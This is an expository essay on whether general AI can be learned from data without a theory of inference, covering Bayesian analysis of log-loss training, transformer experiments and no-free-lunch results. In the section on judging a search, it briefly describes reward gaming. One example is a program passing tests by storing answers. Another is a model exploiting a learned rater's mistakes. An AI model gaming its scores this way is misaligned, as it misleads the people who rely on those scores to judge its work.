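Brain emulation, or copying a brain in software, would avoid the search. It relies on the premise Deutsch takes from physics, that a program can emulate any physical object. The copy needn't be perfect, because people keep reasoning while heat jostles the molecules in their brains and some of their neurons die. So a program that reasons like a person exists in the mathematical sense, even though nobody has written it.

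If Penrose is right that the brain depends on physics no computer can simulate, the argument fails for ordinary computers, though people might still build another device that uses the same physics. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that anybody could model a brain mathematically. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the machine is possible in principle.

Computing power isn't the main obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom give a figure of 1.2 million operations a second for an electrically realistic model of one neuron. A human brain has nearly 10^11 neurons, so simulating all of them would take about 10^17 operations a second, and the fastest supercomputers now exceed 10^18. More detailed models could need a thousand to ten thousand times as many operations.

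Finding out what to put in the simulation is harder. A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 connections, and an emulation would need the strength of each one. Biologists published the wiring of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. For decades nobody could use this map to reproduce everything the worm does, partly because a wiring map leaves out the strength of the connections and the chemicals that change how neurons respond.

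A successful emulation would show that general intelligence can be built without a theory of inference. It would give little support to other approaches, because copying a solution is a different task from finding one.

### Turing's child machine

In 1950 Turing estimated that sixty people, programming at his own rate, might write the program for an adult mind by hand in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He preferred to write a program like a child's mind and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and would therefore be easy to program. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. He also thought the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil, so his plan accepted that people might not understand the finished mind.

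Turing was probably right that a learner can start small. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the strengths of the brain's 10^14 connections, so most of the detail in an adult brain must come from growth and experience. But a short program can still be very hard to find. Babies may be born with expectations about faces, solid objects and language, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find them. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design a learner with so few adjustable numbers and so much ability.

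The machines people have built took much more training than he estimated. Cotra calculates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She also estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. The largest training runs now use some 500 times that, which is still much closer to the computation in one person's lifetime than to that in the whole of evolution. Part of the training may have to supply what a child inherits.

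### What the builders must supply

A machine that learns still needs people to specify how it learns. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of deep learning, and computation is a fifth.

- **Architecture** is a flexible family of programs.
- **Data** are the examples the network learns from.
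- **The task** is a measure of success, usually a number called the loss, which is lower when the network does better.
- **The learning rule** says how to change the parameters after each attempt.
- **Computation** limits how large the family can be and how long the search can last.

The usual learning rule is gradient descent, which moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

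new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the loss at the old θ)

Here θ is a parameter and η sets the size of the step. For example, a network with one parameter might predict y as θ × x and train on one example, in which x is 2 and y is 6. The loss is the squared error, (2θ − 6)², and its slope is 4 × (2θ − 6). If θ starts at 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With η at 0.05, θ moves to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes θ to 2.28, and further steps bring it as close to 3 as needed, though the programmer never entered that value. Large networks follow the same rule with billions of parameters.

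None of the choices on the list is an account of which conclusions evidence supports, but they still matter because they give the learner an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. A family of programs that is too narrow may contain no good program, and if the family contains every program, a learner with a poor search rule won't find a good one in time. The builder has to understand enough to make a good program findable, which is less than she would need to write it.

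Better methods also save computation. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, improved algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected a gain of about 30% a year. Engineers found many of these improvements by experiment, so their understanding of training has grown without a complete theory of inference.

### The problem of the judge

Deutsch objects that an automated search for a thinking program would need a judge that could itself think. If he means every search, evolution is a counterexample, because our ancestors were selected by whether they survived and had children, with no intelligent judge. But that test was slow and wasteful, and an engineer needs one that is faster and less wasteful.

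Next-word prediction can be scored without intelligence. A program hides the next word of a text, has the network assign a probability to each possible word, and computes the log loss from the probability of the actual word. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. A few lines of code can do this even when the hidden word completes an argument that the code can't interpret, because whoever wrote the text has already done the thinking. What a network learns from these scores is a separate question.

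For other tasks, nobody has to know the answer in advance. A computer can run a new program on test cases, or check every step of a formal proof, without being able to write either. If a search proposes a million proofs and a checker accepts one, the result can establish a theorem that nobody had proved.

Deutsch's objection still applies where neither kind of score is available. A checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. Many bad explanations of dark matter would fit all the existing observations. In the comment that The Decoder quotes, Deutsch says science begins with seeing a problem, and a score for prediction doesn't reward a network for that. Scores can also reward the wrong thing. A program meant to sort lists can pass ten known tests by storing the ten answers. Whoever writes the tests has to foresee such tricks, which is harder when the task is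 more open-ended.

People can do some of the judging. In a method Cotra describes, they rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model trains on the predictions. A limited number of human judgements can guide a very long search. But the first model may exploit the second model's mistakes, and people can't reliably rate work they don't understand.

A judge also needs only to tell slightly better candidates from slightly worse ones, over and over, rather than recognise general intelligence from the start, if a smooth path of improvements leads from simple programs to general ones. Shulman and Bostrom's easy hypothesis makes the same assumption about brains. Deutsch thinks no such path exists. He also argues that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. Even if he is right about that, a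 search could arrive at that way of thinking before the people running it knew what it was.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known historical argument for search and learning in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation eventually perform best, by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods running on faster computers overtook those systems.

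The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, with programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton advised researchers to build methods of discovery into their systems and leave out what people have already discovered.

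The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Networks for recognising images, for example, succeeded partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture. Sutton's lesson can still hold, since that assumption is far more general than a description of a cat. But Sutton's examples are then evidence against building in detailed knowledge of a subject, not against understanding how to make machines learn.

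His examples are also ones where success is easy to measure. Chess and Go have exact rules for who has won, and speech researchers can compare a machine's output with a transcript. These examples show what search and learning can do once someone has a way to measure success, so they don't answer Deutsch's point about cases where nobody does.

### Alchemy and steam engines

In December 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award speech at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemy had worked, since alchemists contributed to metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals inside a network. He complained that people repeated its inventors' explanation of why it worked without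 evidence. The following year, MIT researchers reported that the technique's success had little to do with the effect its inventors had named.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He said engineers had usually built things before anyone could explain them, citing the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane, which came before the theories of optics, thermodynamics and aerodynamics. He added that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years because they lacked a theory, despite good evidence that the networks worked.

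LeCun's history is broadly right, and Simon and colleagues use the same examples of engines and aircraft. But a list of inventions that worked before anyone understood them leaves out the ones that never worked, a selection effect much like the one in the argument from evolution. Alchemists tried for centuries to make gold, but they could never have succeeded with furnaces and acids, because changing one element into another takes a nuclear reaction. The list shows that engineers can sometimes succeed without a theory, but it doesn't show whether they can build general intelligence without one.

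The aeroplane is also only a partial example of building without theory. When the Wright brothers' gliders produced less lift than they expected from published tables, they built a small wind tunnel and measured about two hundred wing shapes. They had no general theory of lift, but they had reliable knowledge of the part of the problem they needed to solve. AI engineers do something similar when they test a method on many small networks before paying for a large one.

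LeCun's answer also doesn't address much of Rahimi's concern about systems that affect health care and public debate. Steam engines did useful work for generations while their boilers kept exploding and killing people. Engineers may similarly be able to build a generally intelligent machine without understanding it, yet be unable to predict when it will fail.

### The theory of learning so far

Rahimi's complaint was still largely true in April 2026, when Simon and colleagues wrote that people train neural networks by methods found mostly through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They expected this to change, and proposed the name "learning mechanics" for a science that would describe training the way physics describes motion.

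Mathematicians can already solve a few simplified networks exactly. One kind, the deep linear network, multiplies its input x by several parameters in turn. With two parameters, a and b, the prediction is a × b × x. This network can represent only what a single parameter could, but it learns differently, because the slope of the loss for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter. If both start near zero, neither changes much at first, and then each speeds the other up. Larger networks often show similar long pauses followed by sudden progress.

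Other results are closer to practice. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as networks, data and computation grow, so engineers can use small training runs to plan a large one. Engineers also have rules for choosing settings such as the step size η on a small network and carrying them over to a bigger one. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing in a network is hidden from researchers, who can record every parameter at every step. Networks are still hard to understand because so many parts interact.

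Even if this science succeeds, it will not be a theory of inference. It aims to predict broad features of training, such as how quickly errors fall, and its founders say it shouldn't try to describe everything. An engineer might use it to predict that a network will get 95% of a set of medical diagnoses right, without being able to explain why the symptoms in any one case support the diagnosis. The science would help her specify a process that finds good reasoning, but engineers have already been running such processes without it.

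## How can training find methods of inference that nobody wrote down?

Next-word prediction is scored by log loss. When the training data come from many different sources, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the one that makes Bayesian predictions. Training therefore pushes a network towards those predictions, even if its programmers know nothing about Bayesian inference, and even though the formula for log loss doesn't include priors, hypotheses or Bayes' rule.

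### Why log loss rewards Bayesian predictions

Suppose a factory makes coins, and each coin's chance of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For each training sequence, a programmer tosses a new coin repeatedly and records the results. Her network, which is never given θ, reads each record one toss at a time and gives a probability that the next toss will be heads.

Suppose that after a certain record of tosses, the next toss is heads in a fraction p of cases, and the network gives heads a probability of q. Its expected log loss is:

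L(q) = −p × ln q − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is zero only when q equals p, and the loss is higher everywhere else. So the best answer is the actual frequency of heads among all the cases that begin with the same record.

Among 60 million training sequences, about three million begin heads, heads, tails, heads, because a coin with chance θ of heads begins this way with probability θ³ × (1 − θ), which averages 1/20 over the factory's coins. The probability of the same beginning followed by another head averages 1/30, so about two million of those three million sequences have heads on the fifth toss. That frequency is therefore 2/3, which is what Laplace's formula, (h + 1) / (n + 2), gives for three heads in four tosses.

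The network can learn Laplace's rule without anyone programming it. Coins that favour heads are more likely to produce three heads in the first four tosses, so they are overrepresented among the three million sequences that begin this way. The mixture of coins behind those sequences is the posterior, and the share of the sequences that continue with heads is the posterior predictive, 2/3. Predicting 2/3 gives an expected loss of 0.637, compared with 0.654 for the raw frequency of 3/4 and 0.693 for 1/2. Gradient descent tends to move the network towards the prediction with the lowest loss, for this and every other record of tosses.

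The same reasoning works for any collection of sources. If s is a source and c is everything the network has read so far, the best probability for the next symbol y is:

q(y | c) = Σ[s] P(y | c, s) × P(s | c)

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give a short general proof that assumes nothing about the network's design.

Coins from a different factory would lead to a different rule. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one network on coins whose chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. After three heads in four tosses, the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin is the 0.8 kind, so the best prediction for heads on the next toss is 13/17, or about 0.76. The training program can stay the same because the prior is in the data. The programmer supplies only coins, a flexible network and a score, whereas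 the search for the best k in (h + k) / (n + 2k) required a programmer to supply that formula.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof describes the lowest possible loss, which a real network may never reach because it is too small, its design is unsuitable, or training stops too early. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) lists the assumptions, which include a family of predictors rich enough to come close to the ideal one.

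The proof also covers only the kinds of sequence that occur in training. If the factory's coins include some that a trickster swaps after every head, the network can reduce its loss by learning to detect the trick. If no training sequence contains the trick, the proof doesn't imply anything about how the network will respond to it.

Finally, the proof is about the probabilities a network outputs, not the steps that produce them. One network might count heads and tails and combine the counts, while another might store a table of answers for every count up to 100. Both could have the same loss on sequences of up to 100 tosses.

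After next-word prediction, companies usually train a language model further, often with rewards for good answers and a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. Fan shows that the ideal result of this training also looks like Bayes' rule. It multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two answers start at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and earn rewards of 0 and 1, a β of 0.5 raises the second answer to about 0.65. But the reward replaces evidence here, and a rater's approval of an answer isn't the probability of an observation if the answer is true, so the resemblance to Bayes' rule doesn't show that the evidence supports the new probabilities.

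### Experiments where the right answer is known

Researchers can test how close real networks get by training them on artificial data for which they can calculate the Bayesian prediction. Agarwal and colleagues call these set-ups "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one, a secret code matches each of 20 symbols to a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees some matches and must predict the output for a new symbol. After 15 matches, five outputs remain, so the Bayesian prediction gives each a probability of 1/5.

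There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes, and training used only 100,000, so memorising codes wouldn't help. A small transformer, the network design behind current language models, learned to eliminate the used outputs and spread its probability over the rest. On average, it misplaced 2.7% of its probability. Agarwal and colleagues call this exact Bayesian inference. "Exact" is slightly too strong, but the network had clearly learned the method. They limit the claim to what the network computes from its input, on tasks that involve eliminating hypotheses or tracking a hidden state.

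Their other tests show that log loss alone isn't enough. One task was to read 16 pairs of symbols and then, given the first symbol of a pair, recall the second. The transformer got every answer right. An LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, got 0.5% right, about the same as guessing. The two models had roughly the same number of parameters and trained on the same task, so the difference came from their designs.

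In the study by Feder and Urbanke, small transformers closely followed the Bayesian calculation for coins. On coins from the factory with only two kinds, the network trained on that factory beat a network trained on the uniform one by 2.293 bits of log loss over 256 predictions. For ideal Bayesians with the two priors, the difference on the same tosses was 2.290 bits. (A bit is the loss from giving a probability of 1/2 to what happens.)

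A harder task required more capacity and training. Each of 16 symbols stood for a hidden pair of values, and the two values followed separate patterns. The assignment of pairs to symbols changed with every sequence, and a predictor could learn much faster by working it out. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer networks lost about 0.14 bits per symbol more than a predictor given a full description of the source. By the same measure, a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs would have lost 0.124, and one that inferred them would have lost 0.038. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040.

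Feder and Urbanke then tested networks on data unlike their training data. They trained a network on 64 symbols that stood for pairs in a fixed way, and scrambled the symbols in the test. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior would keep fitting two separate patterns that no longer existed. They calculated that it would lose 2.237 bits per symbol as a result, however long the test went on. After 1,024 symbols, the network was losing 2.309 bits and the Bayesian calculation 2.299. So the network had learned the Bayesian predictor's misspecification along with its method, and Bayesian theory predicted how the network would fail.

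Two different posteriors can lead to the same prediction, so good predictions don't fully reveal which hypotheses a network assigns high probability. To learn more, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, had a network trained on coin flips generate long sequences and counted the share of heads in each. With nothing in the input, these shares were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, like the coins' probabilities of heads in training. After an input with 5 heads and 27 tails, their distribution closely matched the correct posterior.

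Aswadi and colleagues also confirmed an earlier and more surprising finding about what happens when the factory makes only a limited number of kinds of coin. The predictor with the lowest loss then allows for only those kinds. Networks behave like that predictor when there are few kinds, but as the number grows, they start to behave as if any coin were possible, even though this slightly increases their training loss. In some intermediate cases, networks generalise this way early in training and later specialise in the kinds in their training data. A network that stops short of the optimum in the proof may therefore cope better with unfamiliar coins.

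### Training on every program

If the coin factory is replaced by a universal machine running random programs, and a network trains on the machine's output, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on data from such machines, hoping that a wide enough range of patterns would lead the networks to general strategies for prediction. They concluded that the data were valuable for training and that networks could learn such strategies.

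According to *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), transformers often did best of all the designs on sequences no longer than those in training, but often did worst on longer ones. One possible reason is that the transformer wasn't trained on the markers it used for positions beyond 256. If so, the design may have kept the network from learning a general method that it could apply to longer sequences, and marking positions differently might help.

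Training cannot produce the ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, because it is uncomputable and a network is a computable program. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger result by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. The paper also describes an ideal method for learning the universal prior from data, but that method is uncomputable too. The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, that training on more varied sources can produce more widely useful methods of prediction.

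Other researchers have applied the same idea to practical problems, using a narrower range of artificial training data. Samuel Müller and colleagues trained prior-data fitted networks on artificial datasets drawn from a prior they had chosen. Given a real dataset, such a network predicts the missing values immediately, without further training. Aswadi and colleagues say that TabPFN, one such network, is the state of the art for prediction from small tables of data. Its builders still chose the prior, but they didn't have to carry out the Bayesian calculation, which often makes such methods impractical.

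### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Nobody designed the process that produces human writing, but each document has hidden features, such as its topic and its author's style, that help predict the next word. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues used this to explain in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. On their account, a model that has learned to infer a document's hidden features can also infer from a few translated sentences that the task is translation.

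The explanation is plausible, but nobody can calculate the correct posterior for ordinary text. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) therefore returned to coins in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave several open language models prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of heads and tails. Every model initially favoured heads. Models not yet trained to follow instructions gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% even when the prompt stated the coin's bias. Adding example tosses to the prompt worked better. Three examples improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 didn't correct them completely.

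In another test, the coin's chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% after 50 tosses. The models' predictions followed Bayes' rule closely when Gupta and colleagues assumed that older tosses counted slightly less than recent ones. Laplace's rule counts all tosses equally, so by that standard the models were wrong. But a Bayesian who suspected the coin might change would also discount old tosses. Whether a model's updating counts as Bayesian can therefore depend on which prior the researcher attributes to it, and a researcher who chooses the prior after seeing the results can make many mistakes look Bayesian.

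*BayesBench* (2026) gave language models 100 tosses from coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads and compared their predictions with Laplace's rule, using a prior fixed in advance. The models usually adjusted their predictions in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became much too confident, so larger models weren't consistently closer to the Bayesian answer.

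A stricter test, which doesn't require the researcher to know the model's prior, checks whether the model's current prediction equals the average it should expect of its next one. After three heads in four tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 4/6. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of these new predictions, weighted by the probability of each outcome under the rule, is (4/6 × 5/7) + (2/6 × 4/7) = 4/6, the same as the old prediction. A forecaster who expects her own forecast to rise on average should already have raised it. Every Bayesian's predictions have this property, which makes them a martingale.

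Fabian Falck and colleagues applied this test in 2024 by letting language models continue sequences with their own predictions. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* that the models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral, failed. Language models also tend to fail a test of whether the order of examples affects their predictions. If a coin's chance of landing heads stays fixed, the order of earlier tosses shouldn't affect a Bayesian's prediction, but shuffling the same examples often changes a language model's prediction.

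Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these failures rule out exact Bayesian inference, but ask how much they worsen predictions. This can be measured because, when the data come from the Bayesian's own prior, a predictor's expected extra log loss equals the total distance between its probabilities and the Bayesian ones. After 256 earlier tosses, a 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 language model lost 0.020 bits per prediction more than the Bayesian, and a 14-billion-parameter version lost 0.011 more. The researchers calculated these figures after mixing 1% of an even split into the models' probabilities, which prevents extreme losses.

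For comparison, predicting that a fair coin has a 58% chance of landing heads carries a penalty of about 0.019 bits. That error is small, but an ideal Bayesian would rarely be so far off after 256 tosses. Chlon and colleagues also found that the models' predictions were closer to Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies, especially with few examples. So these models learned something like Laplace's caution about small samples, but not a consistent set of beliefs.

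The same gap between performance and consistency appears when networks choose actions. Chen and colleagues trained transformers on problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees the payout. In theory, with unlimited data and a large enough network, this training leads to posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Such an agent's choices should depend only on how often it has tried each machine and on each machine's total payout.

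The networks' choices changed when Chen and colleagues sorted the record of payments by size. A network redesigned to ignore order still changed its choices when they replaced individual payments with others that had the same total. The networks also failed nearly all the martingale tests. Yet in one set of problems, a network earned almost as much as an ideal posterior sampler. The tests used 5,000 sampled cases, enough to detect small systematic differences, so a network could fail them and still be close to Bayesian. The results do show that an agent can make good decisions without consistent beliefs.

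### A preference for simple functions

The log loss proof doesn't explain why a network does well on sequences that weren't in its training data, since many settings of its parameters may fit that data equally well. Part of the explanation seems to be that most networks have an inductive bias towards simple functions.

Choosing a network's parameters at random is different from choosing its function at random. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when a × x + b × y is above zero and "no" otherwise. It always outputs "no" when both inputs are 0, which leaves three other input combinations and eight possible ways to assign outputs to them. If all eight were equally likely, "always no" would have a probability of 1/8. But the network always outputs "no" when a and b are both negative, which happens 1/4 of the time if their signs are random.

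*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues, reports the same effect in larger networks. They chose the parameters at random, without any training, and recorded which functions of yes-or-no inputs the networks computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. As *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) explains, this bias helps if the patterns in real data also tend to be simple, because the network is then more likely to find a function that not only fits the data but is close to the true pattern.

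This bias toward simplicity resembles Solomonoff's rule of giving shorter programs more weight, but nobody had to list the programs or their weights. The resemblance is loose because researchers measure simplicity with computable substitutes for program length. The bias also depends on the network's design, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes settings in which it breaks down, although engineers don't normally use them. The bias helps only in a world with suitable patterns, since no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that does best on every possible pattern. It therefore doesn't answer Hume's doubt about induction, because engineers could have found networks that suit the world by trial and error without being able to justify the assumption that the world will continue to suit them.

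### What a general agent must learn about its world

A generally intelligent machine has to act as well as predict. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that an agent could behave intelligently without an internal model of its surroundings, since it can always look at them directly. If he was right, builders could skip the difficult work of getting a machine to learn how the world works.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must learn a world model to achieve many different goals over many steps. Here, a world model is a table of the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation. The paper shows that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for suitable goals can work out such a table from them.

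For example, suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We let an agent choose between two goals. It can press a red button and then pull the lever 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a blue button and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. A competent agent presses blue when k is small and red when k is large, switching when k is about 70. We can therefore estimate the probability that the door opens from where the agent switches.

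Real agents make mistakes, so the estimate has an error. Suppose an agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for goals with up to n steps. The error in the estimate of P is then at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 1/2 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals with 101 steps and 0.024 for goals with 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets this standard for long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action, so such an agent needn't have an accurate model.

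The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of situations, that the agent can reach each one from any other, and that the world's rules never change. It also assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random and can't see everything, and shows that the agent needs to achieve fewer kinds of goal than the original theorem required. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random world with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

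In the theorem, "contains a world model" means only that a world model can be recovered from the agent's choices. Even Ngo's enormous lookup table would contain one by this definition. Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

The theorem means that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. That is a real difficulty, but a different one from the difficulty described in theory-first arguments. A world model is a collection of facts about what leads to what, closer to Norton's facts about bismuth than to a general theory of which conclusions evidence supports. An agent can acquire this model through training, without anybody writing it down.

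### Vindicated or bypassed?

These results support using the Bayesian ideal as a standard. It specifies the predictions that training pushes a network toward, and Feder and Urbanke used it to calculate a network's mistakes before measuring them. At least for small tasks with known sources, this demonstrates the kind of usefulness Ngo asked Bayesians to show.

They give much less support to strong Bayesianism. In the coin factory, the prior is the proportion of coins of each kind, so a statistician who rejects degrees of belief could accept every step of the proof. The disputed cases are those without a factory, such as the prior for a new theory of gravity, and the proof doesn't cover them. It also assumes that the builder has chosen log loss as the score.

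Training lets a builder skip most of the theory. She doesn't have to list the hypotheses, choose their priors or calculate a posterior, because the data and the network's inductive bias determine approximate versions of all three. This partly answers the complaint that a Bayesian machine can only choose from a list somebody gave it, since the transformers that worked out hidden pairs were never given a list of possible pairings. But their training rewarded them for finding pairs, and the proof gives no reason to expect a network to form a hypothesis that wouldn't have improved its predictions in training. That leaves open whether training on existing knowledge can produce the kind of new explanations Deutsch means.

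Some researchers would still write Bayesian methods in by hand, but in the software that coordinates language models rather than in the models themselves. This software decides which model or tool to use next, when to ask a person and when to stop. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues argue in *Position* (May 2026) that these decisions should be consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but that the models needn't be Bayesian. One reason they give is that a model's uncertainty about the next word is different from uncertainty about the task. A model may spread probability across several ways of phrasing a correct answer, or give every word of a wrong answer a high probability.

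In one example, several AI agents write and check a piece of code, while a controller keeps updating its estimate of the probability that the code will pass its tests. The controller calls another tool only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a check that would catch any fault costs $20, and releasing faulty code would cost $1,000. If the controller's probability that the code works is 90%, releasing it unchecked has an expected cost of $100, so the check is worth buying. At 99%, the expected cost falls to $10, which is less than the price of the check.

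This is closer to weak Bayesianism than to strong Bayesianism, because it uses Bayesian methods where the hypotheses are few and the costs are clear. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that coordinating agents through written prompts often works well, and that there is little evidence that these systems would do better with an explicit Bayesian layer. Their examples are untested design sketches.

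They also warn that repeated tool calls can give overlapping evidence. Suppose three agents each judge code correctly 80% of the time, and all three approve a program that had an even chance of working. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that it works are 64 to 1. If all three run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the odds are only 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the right answer in both cases, but a person or another learned system has to find out whether the mistakes are independent.

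## Has anyone proved that learning from data cannot get there?

Deutsch and Larson argue that machines that learn from data lack something important, but neither claims a mathematical proof. Other critics claim to have a proof, or something close to one. If they are right, builders should give up on learning as a route to general intelligence, however well networks predict coin tosses.

### Averaging over every possible world

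The oldest results of this kind are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. A small case contains the whole idea. A chemist has melted dozens of samples of bismuth, all of them at 271°C, and has two samples left. For each one she asks whether it will melt at 271°C too. One predictor answers "same as before", which means yes both times. A perverse predictor answers "different from before", which means no both times. There are four possible worlds:

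| First sample | Second sample | Right answers from "same" | Right answers from "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **1** |

Both predictors average one right answer out of two. So does every other predictor, because each sample melts at 271°C in two of the worlds and not in the other two. Seeing the first result before predicting the second doesn't help, since the second sample melts at 271°C in only one of the two worlds that remain. The same reasoning works for any number of unseen cases.

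The dozens of earlier samples did not affect the calculation. If every world has equal weight, past samples are no help in predicting future ones, just as past coin tosses were no help when every sequence was equally likely.

But a learner has to work in only one world. Suppose that, given what chemists know about elements, the world in which both samples melt at 271°C has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. Predicting "same as before" is then right 98% of the time, and predicting "different from before" is right 2% of the time.

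Equal weighting also means that the average is almost entirely over worlds with no pattern to find, and ours doesn't seem to be one of them. If ten yes-or-no features describe each object, there are 1,024 kinds of object and 2^1024 ways to assign a yes-or-no answer to every kind, each of which is a possible world. Fewer than 2^925 programs are 924 bits long or shorter, so fewer than one in 2^99 of these worlds has a description at least 100 bits shorter than a plain list of its answers.

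The theorems do show that no learner can succeed without an inductive bias that suits its world. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole picture. Researchers believe these networks are easy to train on natural images because that design suits such images. He adds that whether induction works depends on what the universe happens to be like, so anyone who claims it can't work in ours needs evidence about ours.

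The theorems don't support the theory-first argument in particular. If engineers wrote a complete theory of inference into a machine by hand, the machine would still be right half the time on average over all possible worlds, and so would a person. Choosing a suitable bias takes some understanding, but engineers can also find one by trial and error, and the usual networks are already biased towards simple functions.

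### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more direct claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, and so that a machine with human-like intelligence is possible in principle, but they say they have proved that nobody can produce one by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

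They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program is certain to exist. Each sample in her data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. A string of n bits describes the situation, and a shorter or longer string describes the behaviour. Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to use these samples to find a program of at most K bits that behaves in a human-like way in new situations.

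The standard for "human-like" is very low. In a situation s, let |Bₛ| be the number of behaviours a person might show and |B| the number of all possible behaviours. The program's behaviour must be one of the human ones with a probability of at least:

|Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The first term is what random choice would achieve. The second is a margin that can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n³. If people might show 4 of 16 possible behaviours, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n, the program needs to be right 26% of the time instead of 25%. Dr. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast as n grows.

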